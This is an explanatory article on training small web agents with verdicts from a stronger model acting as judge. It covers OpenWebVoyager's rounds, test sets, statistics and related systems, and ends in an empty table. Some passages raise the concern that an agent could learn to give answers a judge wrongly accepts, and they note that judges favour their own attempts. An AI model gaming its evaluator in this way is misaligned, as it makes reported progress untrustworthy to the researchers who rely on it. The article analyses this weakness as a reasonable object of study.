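# Training a smaller AI agent on its own attempts, judged by a stronger model

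## What is this kind of training, and what does "without human labels" mean?

A web agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in a browser. It receives a picture or description of the current page, outputs an action such as a click, typing or a scroll, then receives the updated page and continues until it gives an answer or runs out of steps. Other agents operate a whole computer desktop in the same way. Since about 2024, researchers have trained small agents partly on their own attempts. The agent tries a batch of tasks, and a stronger general-purpose model, rather than a person, decides which attempts succeeded. The researchers retrain the agent on the successes, then repeat the cycle with the improved agent and fresh tasks. *OpenWebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) ran three such cycles on live websites, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the stronger model.

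### One attempt at one task

One task was to find a chocolate chip cookie recipe on the site Allrecipes with a five-star rating and a total time under an hour. At each step, the agent gets a screenshot and an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page that lists its links, buttons and text with their roles. The agent writes a line or two of reasoning and outputs an action. The full record of the attempt, from the first screenshot to the final answer, is called a *trajectory*.

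This attempt failed even though the agent had completed all three cycles. It answered "Classic Chocolate Chip Cookies", gave the rating as 4.5 stars, and wrongly added 15 minutes of preparation and 45 minutes of baking to get an hour and ten minutes. By the agent's own figures, the recipe meets neither condition. He et al. think the agent probably mistook the word "Classic" in the accessibility tree for a recipe name. The agent made up the cooking time.

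The *judge* is the model that takes in a trajectory, or the last part of one, and outputs a *verdict* of success or failure. A good judge rejects the cookies. If the judge accepts them, the trajectory is a *false success*, and the agent will train on it as an example of how to do the job. Suppose a judge accepts 40 attempts out of 100, and 30 of those 40 actually succeeded. The *acceptance rate* is 40%, the *precision* (the share of accepted attempts that succeeded) is 75%, and ten false successes go into the training set. A *round* is one pass through the whole loop (propose tasks, attempt them, judge the attempts, retrain). *Drift* is when the gap between what the judge accepts and what actually succeeds widens from round to round.

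### Why the website cannot supply the verdict

Allrecipes returns a page after every click, but nothing on the page shows whether the agent has found what it was asked to find. Other evidence is often available. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists the address the agent reached, changes in the page's structure, and confirmed database transactions. But someone has to decide for each task which evidence counts as success, and researchers cannot see the database behind another company's live site.

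Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, got round this by hosting their own copies of an online shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. They own the database, so a short program can look up whether the order exists. That program is a *rule-based check*: code written for one task that inspects the final state or the answer. (Even here a model does a little of the judging. Where an answer could take many forms, such as "2h58min" or "2 hour 58 minutes", WebArena uses GPT-4 to compare it with the reference.)

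Such checks are slow to write. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 369 desktop tasks, reports that writing and testing a check took about two hours per task, and that building the whole set took roughly 1,800 hours. OpenWebVoyager generates 480 new tasks in every round. At OSWorld's rate, writing and testing checks for them would take about 960 hours per round, and the agent may use each task only once.

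On live sites, the checks would also become outdated. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) drew 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection built on real websites, and found that 47% were either no longer possible or had an outdated reference solution. A program can also make the same mistake as a model and pass an attempt that failed. *Environment Maps* (2026) reports that hand-written checks in the original WebArena style did this in some cases because of formatting errors and hallucinated answers.

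People can judge open-ended attempts, and this literature treats their verdicts as the reference standard. A rule-based check can be reused each time the agent retries a task, but a human label applies to only one attempt, and every round of training produces new attempts to label. Xue and colleagues had at least two people label each trajectory, with a third to settle conflicts, which is feasible for a test of six agents but not for a training run. One typical run in *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) needed 43,200 verdicts, which GPT-4.1 supplied for about $545, or a little over a cent each.

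### What the agent learns from

Once there are trajectories and verdicts, there are several ways to turn them into training.

- *Imitation learning*: the agent copies trajectories that a stronger model produced. GPT-4o finds a suitable cookie recipe, and training makes the small agent likelier to produce the same clicks.
- *Filtered imitation*: the agent trains only on those of its own trajectories that the judge accepted. It tries the cookie task four times, the judge accepts the last attempt, and only that one goes into the training set. Papers call this filtered behaviour cloning or rejection-sampling fine-tuning.
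- *Reinforcement learning*: training makes rewarded behaviour likelier and unrewarded behaviour less likely. The three rejected cookie attempts now count too, as things to do less often.

Yang and colleagues use a version of reinforcement learning that trains the agent on failed attempts as well as successful ones. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if one of four attempts is accepted and gets a reward of 1 while the other three get 0, the accepted attempt scores about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. If all four fail and receive the same reward, they all score zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

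OpenWebVoyager starts with imitation learning and then switches to filtered imitation. Hu and colleagues give the usual argument for not stopping at imitation, which is that copying never optimises for success directly and depends on the quality and variety of the demonstrations. Small errors also compound because they can lead the agent to a page that no demonstration covers. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps.

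### Where the loop comes from

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a network to play the board game Hex with a method they called expert iteration. A slow search through possible moves finds strong ones, the faster network learns to imitate them, and the improved network then guides the search to even stronger moves. The rules of Hex determine who won, so people don't have to label the results.

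Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, took expert iteration as inspiration for training language models to reason. The model writes out its reasoning for each question, the researchers keep the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, retrain on it, and repeat. They also showed that this is approximately reinforcement learning. Give an attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The standard update weights each attempt by its reward, so the wrong ones get multiplied by zero and drop out, which is exactly what the filter does. The price is that problems the model never solves teach it nothing, and improvement ends when it stops solving new ones. (Their workaround was to show the model the correct answer and let it reason backwards.)

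STaR keeps an attempt if its answer matches an answer key. Filtered imitation for web agents works the same way, except that it keeps an attempt if a judge accepts it. Unlike the key, the judge is only usually right, and most of what can go wrong with the method follows from that difference.

The loop also needs tasks. *Self-Instruct* (2022) reduced the human effort of writing them by having people write 175 seed tasks and a language model generate more like them.

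He, Yao and colleagues (2024) introduced the judge in *WebVoyager*, an earlier project by much of the OpenWebVoyager team. They assembled 643 tasks on 15 live websites, using self-instruct and checking the results by hand. Only 22.3% of the tasks have a fixed answer. The rest are open-ended, have too many right answers to list, or depend on changing information such as flight prices. So they gave GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, the task, the agent's answer and the screenshots, and asked it to judge whether the agent had succeeded. On 300 tasks, its verdicts matched human ones 85.3% of the time when it had every screenshot and 75.3% when it had only the last.

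Some of the 85.3% agreement could be due to chance, since two judges who each passed about 58% of attempts at random would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this chance agreement, was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. Before discussing their differences, the human annotators also agreed with one another at 0.70, on a version of kappa for more than two raters. GPT-4o, which the same paper also tested as a judge, reached 0.72 but passed more attempts.

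These figures are from 2024 and have been challenged. Xue and colleagues tested the WebVoyager judge on their own, harder tasks and found that it agreed poorly with people. They also found the WebVoyager tasks too easy, since a simple agent that ran one Google search and opened a result solved 51 out of 100. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) still uses the protocol for comparison with older results, with GPT-4o replacing the now-deprecated GPT-4V. *Weblica* (2026) uses its own GPT-4o judge as a training signal and reports 88% agreement with people.

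WebVoyager used its judge only for scoring. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a judge to choose training data. Its phone-operating agent completed 8 of 52 iPhone test tasks before training, 11 after training on all its own attempts, and 14 after training only on the steps the judge approved. These numbers are small, but a larger Android experiment had a similar result. The improvement over unfiltered training suggests that the judge contributes something beyond extra practice.

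### The test sets

Four collections of tasks come up again and again in this work.

| Test set | Tasks | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (2024) | 643 tasks on 15 live websites | A model judge, checked against people on 300 tasks |
| Mind2Web (2023) | Over 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites, with recorded human actions | Originally a match with the recorded actions; OpenWebVoyager runs some of the tasks live, with GPT-4o as judge |
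| WebArena (2023) | 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of websites | Rule-based checks |
| OSWorld (2024) | 369 tasks on a real desktop system | Rule-based checks, built from 134 evaluation functions |

Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) wanted agents that could handle any website, and the test data in *Mind2Web* reflects that goal. The "cross-task" part has new tasks on familiar sites, "cross-website" has new sites in familiar fields, and "cross-domain" has fields absent from the training data (*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, 2024).

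### What it is easily confused with

In imitation learning, the agent learns to copy the clicks of a stronger model doing the task. In the training described here, the agent does the task itself, and the stronger model only judges whether each attempt succeeded, yes or no. Training on trajectories that a judge has filtered is still imitation if another model produced them. *Weblica* does this in its first training stage, using a judge to pick out successful trajectories from a separate 32-billion-parameter model. Most systems combine the two methods, which makes it harder to tell how much of an agent's gain came from its own attempts.

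**A model grading itself.** In this arrangement, the same model produces the work and decides whether it passes. *WebWorld* (2026), which trains models to write interactive web pages, argues that this leads to pages that look right but often break when someone clicks on them. It therefore re-runs each page in a browser and accepts only those that work. Without that test, the gain from training nearly disappeared. A separate judge offers some protection, though possibly less than it seems. In the WebVoyager experiments, He and colleagues had GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each judge attempts by all three, and each gave its own attempts the highest success rate. Xue and colleagues are less worried about this bias when the judge looks mainly at screenshots, since those aren't written by a language model.

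**Reinforcement learning on rule-based checks.** This method can retrain the agent in the same way, but a program checks the attempts instead of a model. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), an agent attempts tasks on cloned websites, a program queries the site's database to decide which attempts succeeded, and the agent retrains on those, round after round. Which approach researchers take seems to depend mostly on where the agent trains. Yang and colleagues compare thirteen training pipelines, and the three that train on the open web all rely on model judges. The ones with purely rule-based rewards use simulated or self-hosted sites, or no live environment.

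### What "without human labels" covers

The phrase has a narrow meaning: during training, no person marks the agent's attempts as successes or failures. For OpenWebVoyager that is accurate.

The phrase "without human labels" doesn't cover who wrote the tasks or who checked the judge. People wrote many of the tasks OpenWebVoyager started from. The only reason to trust a verdict from GPT-4V or GPT-4o is that someone compared a sample of such verdicts with human ones, so the method still depends on a few hundred human labels, even though the agent isn't trained on them. OpenWebVoyager relies on a sample from another paper. It justifies its judge by arguing that checking a trajectory is much easier than producing a correct one, and by citing the agreement with human verdicts measured in WebVoyager. That agreement was measured on attempts by an agent running on GPT-4V, which succeeded more than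 half the time, while the agent OpenWebVoyager set out to train was much weaker.

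## How does one round work, step by step?

OpenWebVoyager trains the same agent four times, first on GPT-4o's demonstrations and then once in each of three rounds. This account follows the version He and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2025, which differs in a few places from their October 2024 preprint.

### What the agent sees and can do

The agent is Idefics2-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that takes images and text as input. He et al. chose it partly because its original training included documents that mix text with several pictures, which roughly resemble a browsing session.

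At each step the agent receives a screenshot of the current page and an accessibility tree, which gives every element of the page a number. On one Apple page, the tree includes the lines "[4] link 'Store'" and "[5] button 'Store menu'". To press that button, the agent outputs "Click [5]", and a browser-automation program looks up the button's position and clicks there. The original WebVoyager agent read these numbers from labels drawn onto the screenshot. Open models were bad at this, so OpenWebVoyager leaves the screenshots unmarked and relies mostly on the tree.

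The agent has seven actions. It can click an element, type into a text box and press enter, scroll, go back a page, wait five seconds, restart from Google Search, or give an answer, which ends the attempt. If an action fails to execute, the agent gets an error message with instructions to check the element and format and try again.

The agent's input must fit into 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A screenshot uses 64 tokens and a tree uses far more, so the agent gets the three latest screenshots, the tree of the current page only, and all of its own earlier reasoning and actions. If a price appeared several pages ago and the agent didn't write it down, the agent can no longer see it.

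### The imitation stage

The loop needs an agent that succeeds at least occasionally, because a round with no accepted attempts adds nothing to the training data. Open models of this kind could hardly browse the web without special training, so He and colleagues began with demonstrations. They collected 1,516 tasks on 48 websites and had GPT-4o attempt them using the WebVoyager software. If GPT-4o ran out of steps before answering, it got one more try. This produced 1,165 finished trajectories, totaling 7,253 steps.

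He and colleagues describe the filter in two incompatible ways. In the introduction, they write that the agent learned from trajectories in which GPT-4o completed the task. In the method section, they write that they dropped only the unfinished trajectories and kept all 1,165 finished ones, including failures. The second description is probably accurate, since it comes with the numbers. The preprint has the same discrepancy.

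If the agent copied some of GPT-4o's failures, it went on copying them, because these demonstrations stay in the training data for every later round. There may be few such failures, since He and colleagues mention that GPT-4o's finish rate and success rate were close.

### The training objective

Training adjusts the agent's weights so that the recorded reasoning and actions become more probable. Formally, it maximises

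J(θ) = E [ Σₜ ( log π_θ(hₜ | q, cₜ) + log π_θ(aₜ | q, cₜ, hₜ) ) ]

where

- θ is the agent's weights, the numbers that training changes;
- q is a task and τ (which is hidden inside the E) is the trajectory recorded for it;
- E is the average over all pairs of q and τ in the training set D;
- Σₜ adds up the steps of the trajectory, from t = 1 to the last step, T;
- hₜ is the reasoning at step t, and aₜ is the action;
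- cₜ is what the agent had in front of it at step t, meaning the three latest screenshots, the current tree, and all earlier reasoning and actions;
- π_θ(x | y) is the probability that an agent with weights θ outputs x when given y.

Suppose the agent currently gives the recorded reasoning a probability of 0.5 and, after that reasoning, gives the recorded click a probability of 0.2. The two logarithms are −0.69 and −1.61, which add up to −2.30. That is the logarithm of 0.1, the probability of producing both. If training raises the click's probability to 0.4, the sum goes up to −1.61. (Real probabilities are much smaller, since the reasoning consists of many tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.)

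The later rounds use the same formula with a different D. GPT-4o's judgement affects the agent only by determining which trajectories are in D, and the training treats each of them exactly like a demonstration.

### One task through a round

He and colleagues print a complete attempt at a GitHub task, which was to find the latest release of a software project called Electron and report its version number and date. The agent had finished all its training by then, but an attempt during a round works the same way. It took six steps:

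1. Click GitHub's search button.
2. Restart from Google, on the mistaken belief that searching GitHub required a login.
3. Type "electron/electron GitHub releases" into Google.
4. Click a search result.
5. Click the link for version 33.0.0-beta.4.
6. Answer with that version and the date, 25 September 2024.

Suppose this task had been one of the 480 in a round. A language model would have written it, along with nine others for GitHub, by imitating existing tasks. Say the agent runs out of steps on its first attempt and fails. It starts again from GitHub with no memory of the failure, and this time it takes the six steps above. GPT-4o receives the task, the answer and the screenshots and gives one verdict on the whole attempt. He et al. count the attempt as a success, although the answer is a beta version, which a strict judge might not accept as the latest release.

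The agent then moves on to the next task, and the six steps become six training examples. The input for the fifth example is the task, the reasoning and actions from steps 1 to 4, the screenshots from steps 3 to 5, and the tree of the current page. The target output is the reasoning for step 5 and the click on the version link.

Step 2 is also in the training set, with the same weight as the other steps. Because the attempt succeeded, the agent learns to abandon GitHub's search for a false reason. A verdict on a whole trajectory doesn't show which steps were useful and which were needless. The habit of restarting may still be worth having. Between the end of the imitation stage and the end of the third round, the number of WebVoyager test attempts that included a restart rose from 61 to 142 out of 643, and the number of those that succeeded rose from 8 to 40.

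### Why sampling is random, and when it stops

Retrying a task only helps if the agent does something different the second time. He and colleagues therefore raise the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the output is, to 1.2. The model scores every candidate for the next token, divides the scores by the temperature, and converts the results to probabilities. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps between candidates. If one candidate has an 80% chance and its only rival has 20%, a temperature of 1.2 changes this to about 76% and 24%. An attempt contains many such choices, so small shifts are enough to produce different clicks.

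In the first round, retries roughly tripled the number of its own successes the agent could learn from. About 50 tasks had an accepted attempt on the first try. The second try added 44, the third 23, the fourth 15 and the fifth 20, for a total of 152.

The agent stops trying a task as soon as GPT-4o accepts an attempt. The preprint describes this rule in a table caption but omits it from the algorithm, and the ACL version adds it there. The rule saves time, since each attempt takes about three minutes on a live website. The first round's roughly 2,000 attempts would take about 100 hours if run one at a time. The rule also limits each task to one trajectory. Without it, an easy task could add five nearly identical solutions to the training set, while a hard task added one or none.

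One drawback is that the agent keeps the first accepted attempt, which may not be the best. Another is that the judge has five chances to wrongly accept an attempt at a task the agent can't do. If GPT-4o wrongly accepted 5% of failed attempts, each such task would have a 23% chance of putting a false success into the training set.

The table shows all three rounds. Its attempt counts are calculated from the share of tasks that had an accepted attempt after one, two, three and four tries.

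| Round | Tasks | Attempts (approx.) | Accepted | Steps added to training | Attempts per accepted one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 2,007 | 152 | 943 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 480 | 1,886 | 205 | 1,324 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 480 | 1,810 | 207 | 1,333 | 8.7 |

### Retraining on a mixture

After each round, He and colleagues continue training from the previous agent's weights, using that round's accepted attempts plus all 1,165 demonstrations from the imitation stage. They run 300 updates with 64 examples each, for a total of 19,200 examples, so the agent trains on each step in the mixture a little over twice.

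They don't explain why they keep the demonstrations, but one reason may be that the first round's accepted attempts contain only 943 steps. Training on those alone for the same number of updates would repeat each one about 20 times, which tends to make a model memorise its examples and lose other skills. The accepted attempts also come disproportionately from tasks the agent finds easy, while the demonstrations include tasks it can't yet do.

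As a result, the agent's own attempts make up only about 12% of the steps it trains on in the first round and 15% in the second and third. In the rest, it still imitates GPT-4o's demonstrations. He and colleagues report no comparison with an agent given the extra training on those demonstrations alone, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement (from 19.9% to 25.8% on the WebVoyager tasks) came from the agent's own successes.

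He et al. tested whether to keep training on accepted attempts from earlier rounds. Starting from the agent produced by round one, they trained one version on the demonstrations plus round two's successes, and another on the same data plus round one's successes. On 120 WebVoyager tasks, the first version succeeded 23.3% of the time and the second 20.8%. From then on, they used only the newest round's attempts.

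That result is 28 tasks against 25 out of 120, a difference that could easily be luck, so the test gives little reason to think that pooling does harm. Leaving out the round-one attempts also doesn't remove their influence, since the agent had already trained on them once.

The ACL version adds an experiment with a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. After the imitation stage, He and colleagues trained it on the attempts Idefics2 had made in round one, because collecting new ones would have taken too long. Qwen's success rate on five of the WebVoyager sites rose from 25.7% to 31.7%, so accepted attempts can apparently help a model that didn't make them. He and colleagues expect Qwen's own attempts would help it more, but they didn't test this.

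### Demonstrations and verdicts as a use of GPT-4o

Producing a demonstration takes one call to GPT-4o for every step, because GPT-4o chooses each action, whereas judging a whole attempt takes only one call. He and colleagues conclude that it makes sense to stop collecting demonstrations once the agent has basic skills and to use GPT-4o as a judge from then on. In the ACL version, they describe the loop as a more efficient way of distilling GPT-4o, which means transferring its abilities to a smaller model.

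Judging an attempt takes fewer calls than demonstrating one, but the advantage is less clear per trajectory that ends up in the training set. The demonstrations that were kept averaged 6.2 steps, so they took 6.2 calls each. GPT-4o had to judge about 13 attempts for each one it accepted in the first round, and still almost nine in the third.

This comparison is biased against the verdicts because it leaves out the demonstrations that He and colleagues threw away. GPT-4o failed to finish 351 tasks even with a second try. If both tries on each task ran to the 15-step limit that He and colleagues had set in WebVoyager, they used over 10,000 further calls, which would bring the total to about 15 calls per demonstration kept. By that count, the verdicts take fewer calls, but the gap is much smaller than six calls versus one would suggest.

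When the agent is weak, the judge has to read many failed trajectories for each successful one. Starting with more demonstrations therefore reduces the judging needed per success in later rounds, until further demonstrations no longer improve the agent much. He et al. describe this trade-off but don't measure where the improvement levels off.

### Where the tasks come from

In the first round, the agent had no accepted attempts on 328 of the 480 tasks. It tried each of those tasks five times, so 1,640 of its roughly 2,007 attempts, or 82%, contributed nothing to training. The choice of tasks is important because filtered imitation learns only from successes.

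OpenWebVoyager generates its tasks with self-instruct, using earlier tasks as examples. The paper describes no step in the rounds that checks whether a new task is possible on the site or suits the agent's current ability. In one variant of the third round, He and colleagues collected extra attempts for websites where the agent had succeeded on fewer than 40% of tasks, but this didn't help consistently. In the ACL version, they add the explanation that the extra successes came from a few simple tasks and added little variety. They now recommend making each round's tasks different from earlier ones and prioritizing longer trajectories.

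One way to make sure a task is possible is to write it after an agent has done it. The agent explores a website without a goal, and a model then looks at the record and writes a task that those actions would complete. *Learning to Adapt* (2026) describes an earlier method, OS-Genesis, that builds tasks from random exploration in this way. The paper uses the same idea in its own system, SCALE.

The supplement to *Learning to Adapt* includes the instructions for this. For a path of three actions, the task-writing model gets four screenshots, from the starting page to the final one, and must write a single realistic goal that the actions fulfil rather than simply list the clicks. Following a separate instruction, a model then writes the reasoning that could have led to each action. One path, which began with a click on a shop's logo, became the task "Browse the available video game accessories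 under $999.99".

This avoids making five attempts at an impossible task. But the tasks depend on where the exploration went, so they can be unrealistic. Few shoppers, for example, would ask for accessories under $999.99. And if the written task doesn't match what the agent did, the trajectory is paired with a task it doesn't complete, as with a false success.

**Looking for what the agent doesn't understand.** Random exploration spends much of its time on things the agent already knows, such as that clicking a product opens the product's page. SCALE tries to avoid these. It uses one model in three roles:

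1. The *Selector* looks at a page and picks an action whose result seems uncertain, such as clicking the site's logo.
2. The *Predictor* describes what the action will do.
3. The system carries out the action, and the *Judger* compares the prediction with the new page.

If the prediction was right, the system goes back to the previous page and the Selector picks a different action. If it was wrong, the system stores the action with a description of what actually happened. After a fixed number of steps, the Selector and Predictor train on the stored cases, but the Judger does not. GPT-4o later helps turn the explored actions into tasks by working backwards from each action, as described above. This produced 15,042 single-step tasks, 3,780 multi-step tasks and 6,886 questions about page content from 19 websites.

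A second component keeps the agent from getting stuck while exploring. It stores visited pages as a network linked by actions. When the agent has spent more than ten steps on a page without progress, the system tests whether it can predict five actions there. If it gets all five right, the page counts as fully explored and the agent goes to the nearest page that isn't fully explored.

Having a model check its own predictions is less of a problem here because the Judger can see the page that the action led to, which makes its job easier. A bigger problem is that the Judger is instructed to reject vague predictions as well as wrong ones, so some of the "weaknesses" that SCALE finds may just be predictions with too little detail.

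The evidence for SCALE's search is mixed. *Learning to Adapt* compares it with a random walk, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B on self-hosted shopping, classifieds and forum sites. SCALE reached 876 distinct pages and the random walk 399, but the success rates after training were close, at 11.6% with SCALE and 10.4% with the random walk. Most of that difference came from the classifieds site, and the random walk did slightly better on the shopping site.

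**Adjusting the difficulty.** *Self-Guided Hierarchical Exploration for Generalist Foundation Model Web Agents* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with tasks that are too hard. Its system, SAGE, first maps each website. It starts at the homepage, follows the actions most likely to lead to new pages, and records what each page contains and how the pages connect. A task generator uses this map to write the first set of tasks.

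From the second round on, the generator also receives the agent's results. It still writes new tasks from the map, but it also makes easier versions of tasks the agent usually fails and harder versions of tasks it reliably solves. If the agent can't find an apple pie recipe that takes under 30 minutes, has more than four stars and has at least 50 likes, the generator might drop the condition about stars. It can also split a task in two. For example, a question about the price of a table bought yesterday becomes one question about which table it was and another about the price of a given item. To make tasks harder, the generator adds conditions or combines several tasks into one.

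SAGE keeps the first round's tasks in one store and the later ones in another, where new tasks replace old ones at random. Each round draws on both stores, so the agent continues to practise basic tasks while the newer ones get harder.

Filtered imitation trains the agent only on its successes, so the agent learns nothing from a task it fails five times out of five, as with the unsolved problems in STaR. But it might succeed at an easier version of the task, and what it learns from that may help with the original.

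Yang and colleagues tested SAGE without the adjustment, drawing every round's tasks from the same fixed distribution based on the map. On a selection of WebArena tasks, the success rate fell from 39.7% to 35.5% for a 32-billion-parameter agent and from 27.1% to 24.5% for a 7-billion-parameter agent. The full system also searches through several possible action sequences and trains the agent to prefer the successful ones over the failed ones. In a second test, they kept the adjusted tasks but replaced this search and training with ordinary attempts and filtered imitation, as in OpenWebVoyager. The success rate was then 36.9% for the larger agent and 25.2% for the smaller one.

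For both sizes of agent, removing the adjusted tasks lowered performance more than going back to filtered imitation did. The differences are small, but they suggest that a loop like OpenWebVoyager's could gain at least as much from better-chosen tasks as from a more sophisticated training method. Adjusting the tasks gives the judge more influence, however, because its verdicts now also determine which tasks come next. If the judge accepts failed attempts at some kind of task, the generator will make those tasks harder as if the agent had mastered them.

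## How much does the agent gain, and why do the gains flatten?

Over three rounds of training, OpenWebVoyager's success rate on the WebVoyager tasks rose by about six percentage points. On Mind2Web tasks, the rate roughly tripled for websites the agent had trained on but rose only slightly for websites it had never seen. The table shows how many tasks each percentage represents. The OpenWebVoyager paper reports the WebVoyager counts, and the Mind2Web counts follow from the percentages and the number of tasks.

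| Test set | After imitation | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (643 tasks) | 128 (19.9%) | 145 (22.6%) | 146 (22.7%) | 166 (25.8%) |
| Mind2Web, familiar sites (112 tasks) | 7 (6.3%) | 8 (7.1%) | 16 (14.3%) | 22 (19.6%) |
| Mind2Web, unseen sites (106 tasks) | 7 (6.6%) | 8 (7.5%) | 11 (10.4%) | 11 (10.4%) |

### Which gains are bigger than luck

The agent's WebVoyager score rose by 5.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 10.5 points. The improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. If the agent's ability hadn't changed, its scores on two sets of 643 similar tasks would differ by more than 4.6 points only about one time in 20.

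The agent solved 17 more tasks after the first round, one more after the second and 20 more after the third. By the same statistical test, luck could explain any one of these gains. Detecting a three-point gain would take a benchmark of about 1,500 tasks.

On the familiar Mind2Web sites, the rise from 7 to 22 tasks is well beyond chance. Nine of the 15 extra successes were on entertainment sites, where the agent went from 4 to 13 out of 49. On the unseen sites, the agent gained only four tasks, which could easily be luck. It solved 11 tasks on these sites after both the second and the third round, but its successes on entertainment sites fell from five to two while those on shopping sites rose from three to six. These results offer little evidence that practice on some websites helps with others.

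(These estimates treat each test as a fresh sample of tasks. The agents actually attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would probably be more precise. The estimates also ignore luck in training, which He and colleagues can't rule out because they report one score per agent.)

The results for individual websites give some further support. Between the end of imitation and the end of round three, the success rate rose on 12 of the 15 WebVoyager sites, stayed the same on two and fell on one. The rates fluctuated between rounds, though. On the Cambridge Dictionary site, the rate went from 37% to 26%, then 23%, then back to 37%.

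The gains may also be overstated because GPT-4o both chose the training attempts and scored the tests. The agent may have learned partly to give answers that GPT-4o wrongly accepts, which would raise its score just as a gain in ability would. A larger test would reduce the effect of luck, but it wouldn't reveal this problem.

### Where the gains flatten

He et al. also recorded how the agent did on the 480 new tasks in each round. The agent attempts these tasks before that round's training, so the first row below shows how it did after imitation training alone.

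| Agent making the attempts | Gave an answer on the first try | Accepted on the first try | Accepted within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 74.6% | 10.4% | 31.7% |
| After round 1 | 87.1% | 16.0% | 42.7% |
| After round 2 | 91.5% | 18.8% | 43.1% |

The share of tasks accepted within five tries rose by 11 points after the first round of training and by 0.4 points after the second. The WebVoyager score also barely rose after the second round, from 145 tasks to 146.

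This is weaker evidence of a plateau than it looks. Random variation could hide a real gain of about six points between the last two rows, and the rows use different tasks, which may not be equally hard. The score on familiar Mind2Web sites doubled in the same round. The WebVoyager score rose again after round three, and there is no acceptance figure for that agent.

The gains may flatten because the agent becomes more reliable at tasks it can already do without becoming able to do many more. If all tasks were equally hard, an agent that succeeds on 10.4% of first tries would solve 42% of tasks at least once in five tries. The actual figure was 31.7%, because some tasks are much harder than others. For the agent after round two, the same calculation gives 65%, but the actual figure was 43.1%, so the gap more than doubled. More and more of the agent's successes come from tasks it can solve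 fairly often, while most tasks stay out of reach.

It also gives up less often. About a third of the growth in first-try acceptance comes from the agent giving an answer at all instead of running out of steps. The rest comes from GPT-4o accepting a larger share of the answers, up from 14% to 21%. (Some of the additional answers are inventions, which He and colleagues see as a limit on the agent's performance.)

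### Why the loop runs short of useful tasks

Besides getting nothing from tasks it never solves, the agent learns little from tasks it nearly always solves. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the agent's chance of success on one attempt. With up to five attempts, the chance that the task adds a trajectory to the training set is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. The most the agent can improve on that task is 1 − p, the share of attempts it currently fails. Multiplying the two gives a crude measure of how useful the task is:

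usefulness = (1 − p) × (1 − (1 − p)⁵)

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of adding a trajectory | Room to improve | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 2% | 10% | 98% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 83% | 70% | 0.58 |
| 90% | almost 100% | 10% | 0.10 |

A task is most useful for training when the agent solves it about 30% of the time. A task it solves 2% of the time is about a sixth as useful, and so is one it solves 90% of the time. The formula doesn't account for practice on one task helping with another, and without some of that help the agent would never improve on new tasks. But it shows why gains would shrink. As the agent improves, moderately hard tasks become easy, and unless some of the hard tasks become moderately hard to replace them, the agent learns less from each round.

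In OpenWebVoyager, the agent seems to have learned to solve few of the hard tasks. In the third round, 273 of the 480 tasks had no accepted attempt after five tries each, and these tries made up about three quarters of the round's attempts. Adding GPT-4o's trajectories for the hardest websites brought the final WebVoyager score to 27.4%, but this meant going back to training the agent by imitation.

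### Gains that another scorer confirms

The doubt about GPT-4o scoring an agent that it helped train would disappear if something else scored the test. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, come closest to this. They trained agents to use desktop programs, with a judge based on GPT-5-mini supplying the verdicts, and then tested them almost entirely with rule-based checks. (The exceptions are some questions in two scientific programs, where the official check rejected correct answers for their format. There, GPT-5-mini compared the answer with the known one.)

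ACuRL uses reinforcement learning instead of filtered imitation. Its developers started with two agents, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy of each for each of six programs, including a spreadsheet, an email client and an astronomy simulator. After three rounds, all 12 copies had improved on their own program, by between 2.5 and 29 points. The smaller agent's success rate in LibreOffice Impress, which makes slides, rose from 31.1% to 34.2% after the first round, 38.8% after the second and 40.7% after the third.

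The tests have between 15 and 107 tasks, so many of these gains could individually be luck, but luck can't easily explain gains in all twelve. Programs decided nearly all of the results, so the agents can't have achieved those by learning to please a model. This is good evidence that training on a model's verdicts can produce real gains, at least with reinforcement learning and a careful judge.

In OpenWebRL, Yang and colleagues used different judge models for training and testing, which is a partial safeguard. GPT-4.1 judged the training attempts. GPT-4o scored two of the test sets, WebVoyager and the shopping test DeepShop, and o4-mini scored the third, Online-Mind2Web. Averaged over the three, their 4-billion-parameter agent scored 39.3% before training, 52.0% after imitating 412 trajectories from a larger open model, and 68.4% after reinforcement learning. On Online-Mind2Web, reinforcement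 learning raised the number of tasks it completed from 141 to 201 out of 300, far more than luck could explain. But all three judges are OpenAI models and may make some of the same mistakes, so their scores are weaker confirmation than a rule-based check would be.

Pan and colleagues built the judge for their iPhone experiment from open models. One model described each screenshot, and the language model Mixtral read the descriptions and gave the verdict. They don't state in the main text who or what scored the test tasks.

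| Loop | Method | Training judge | Test scorer | Change over the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
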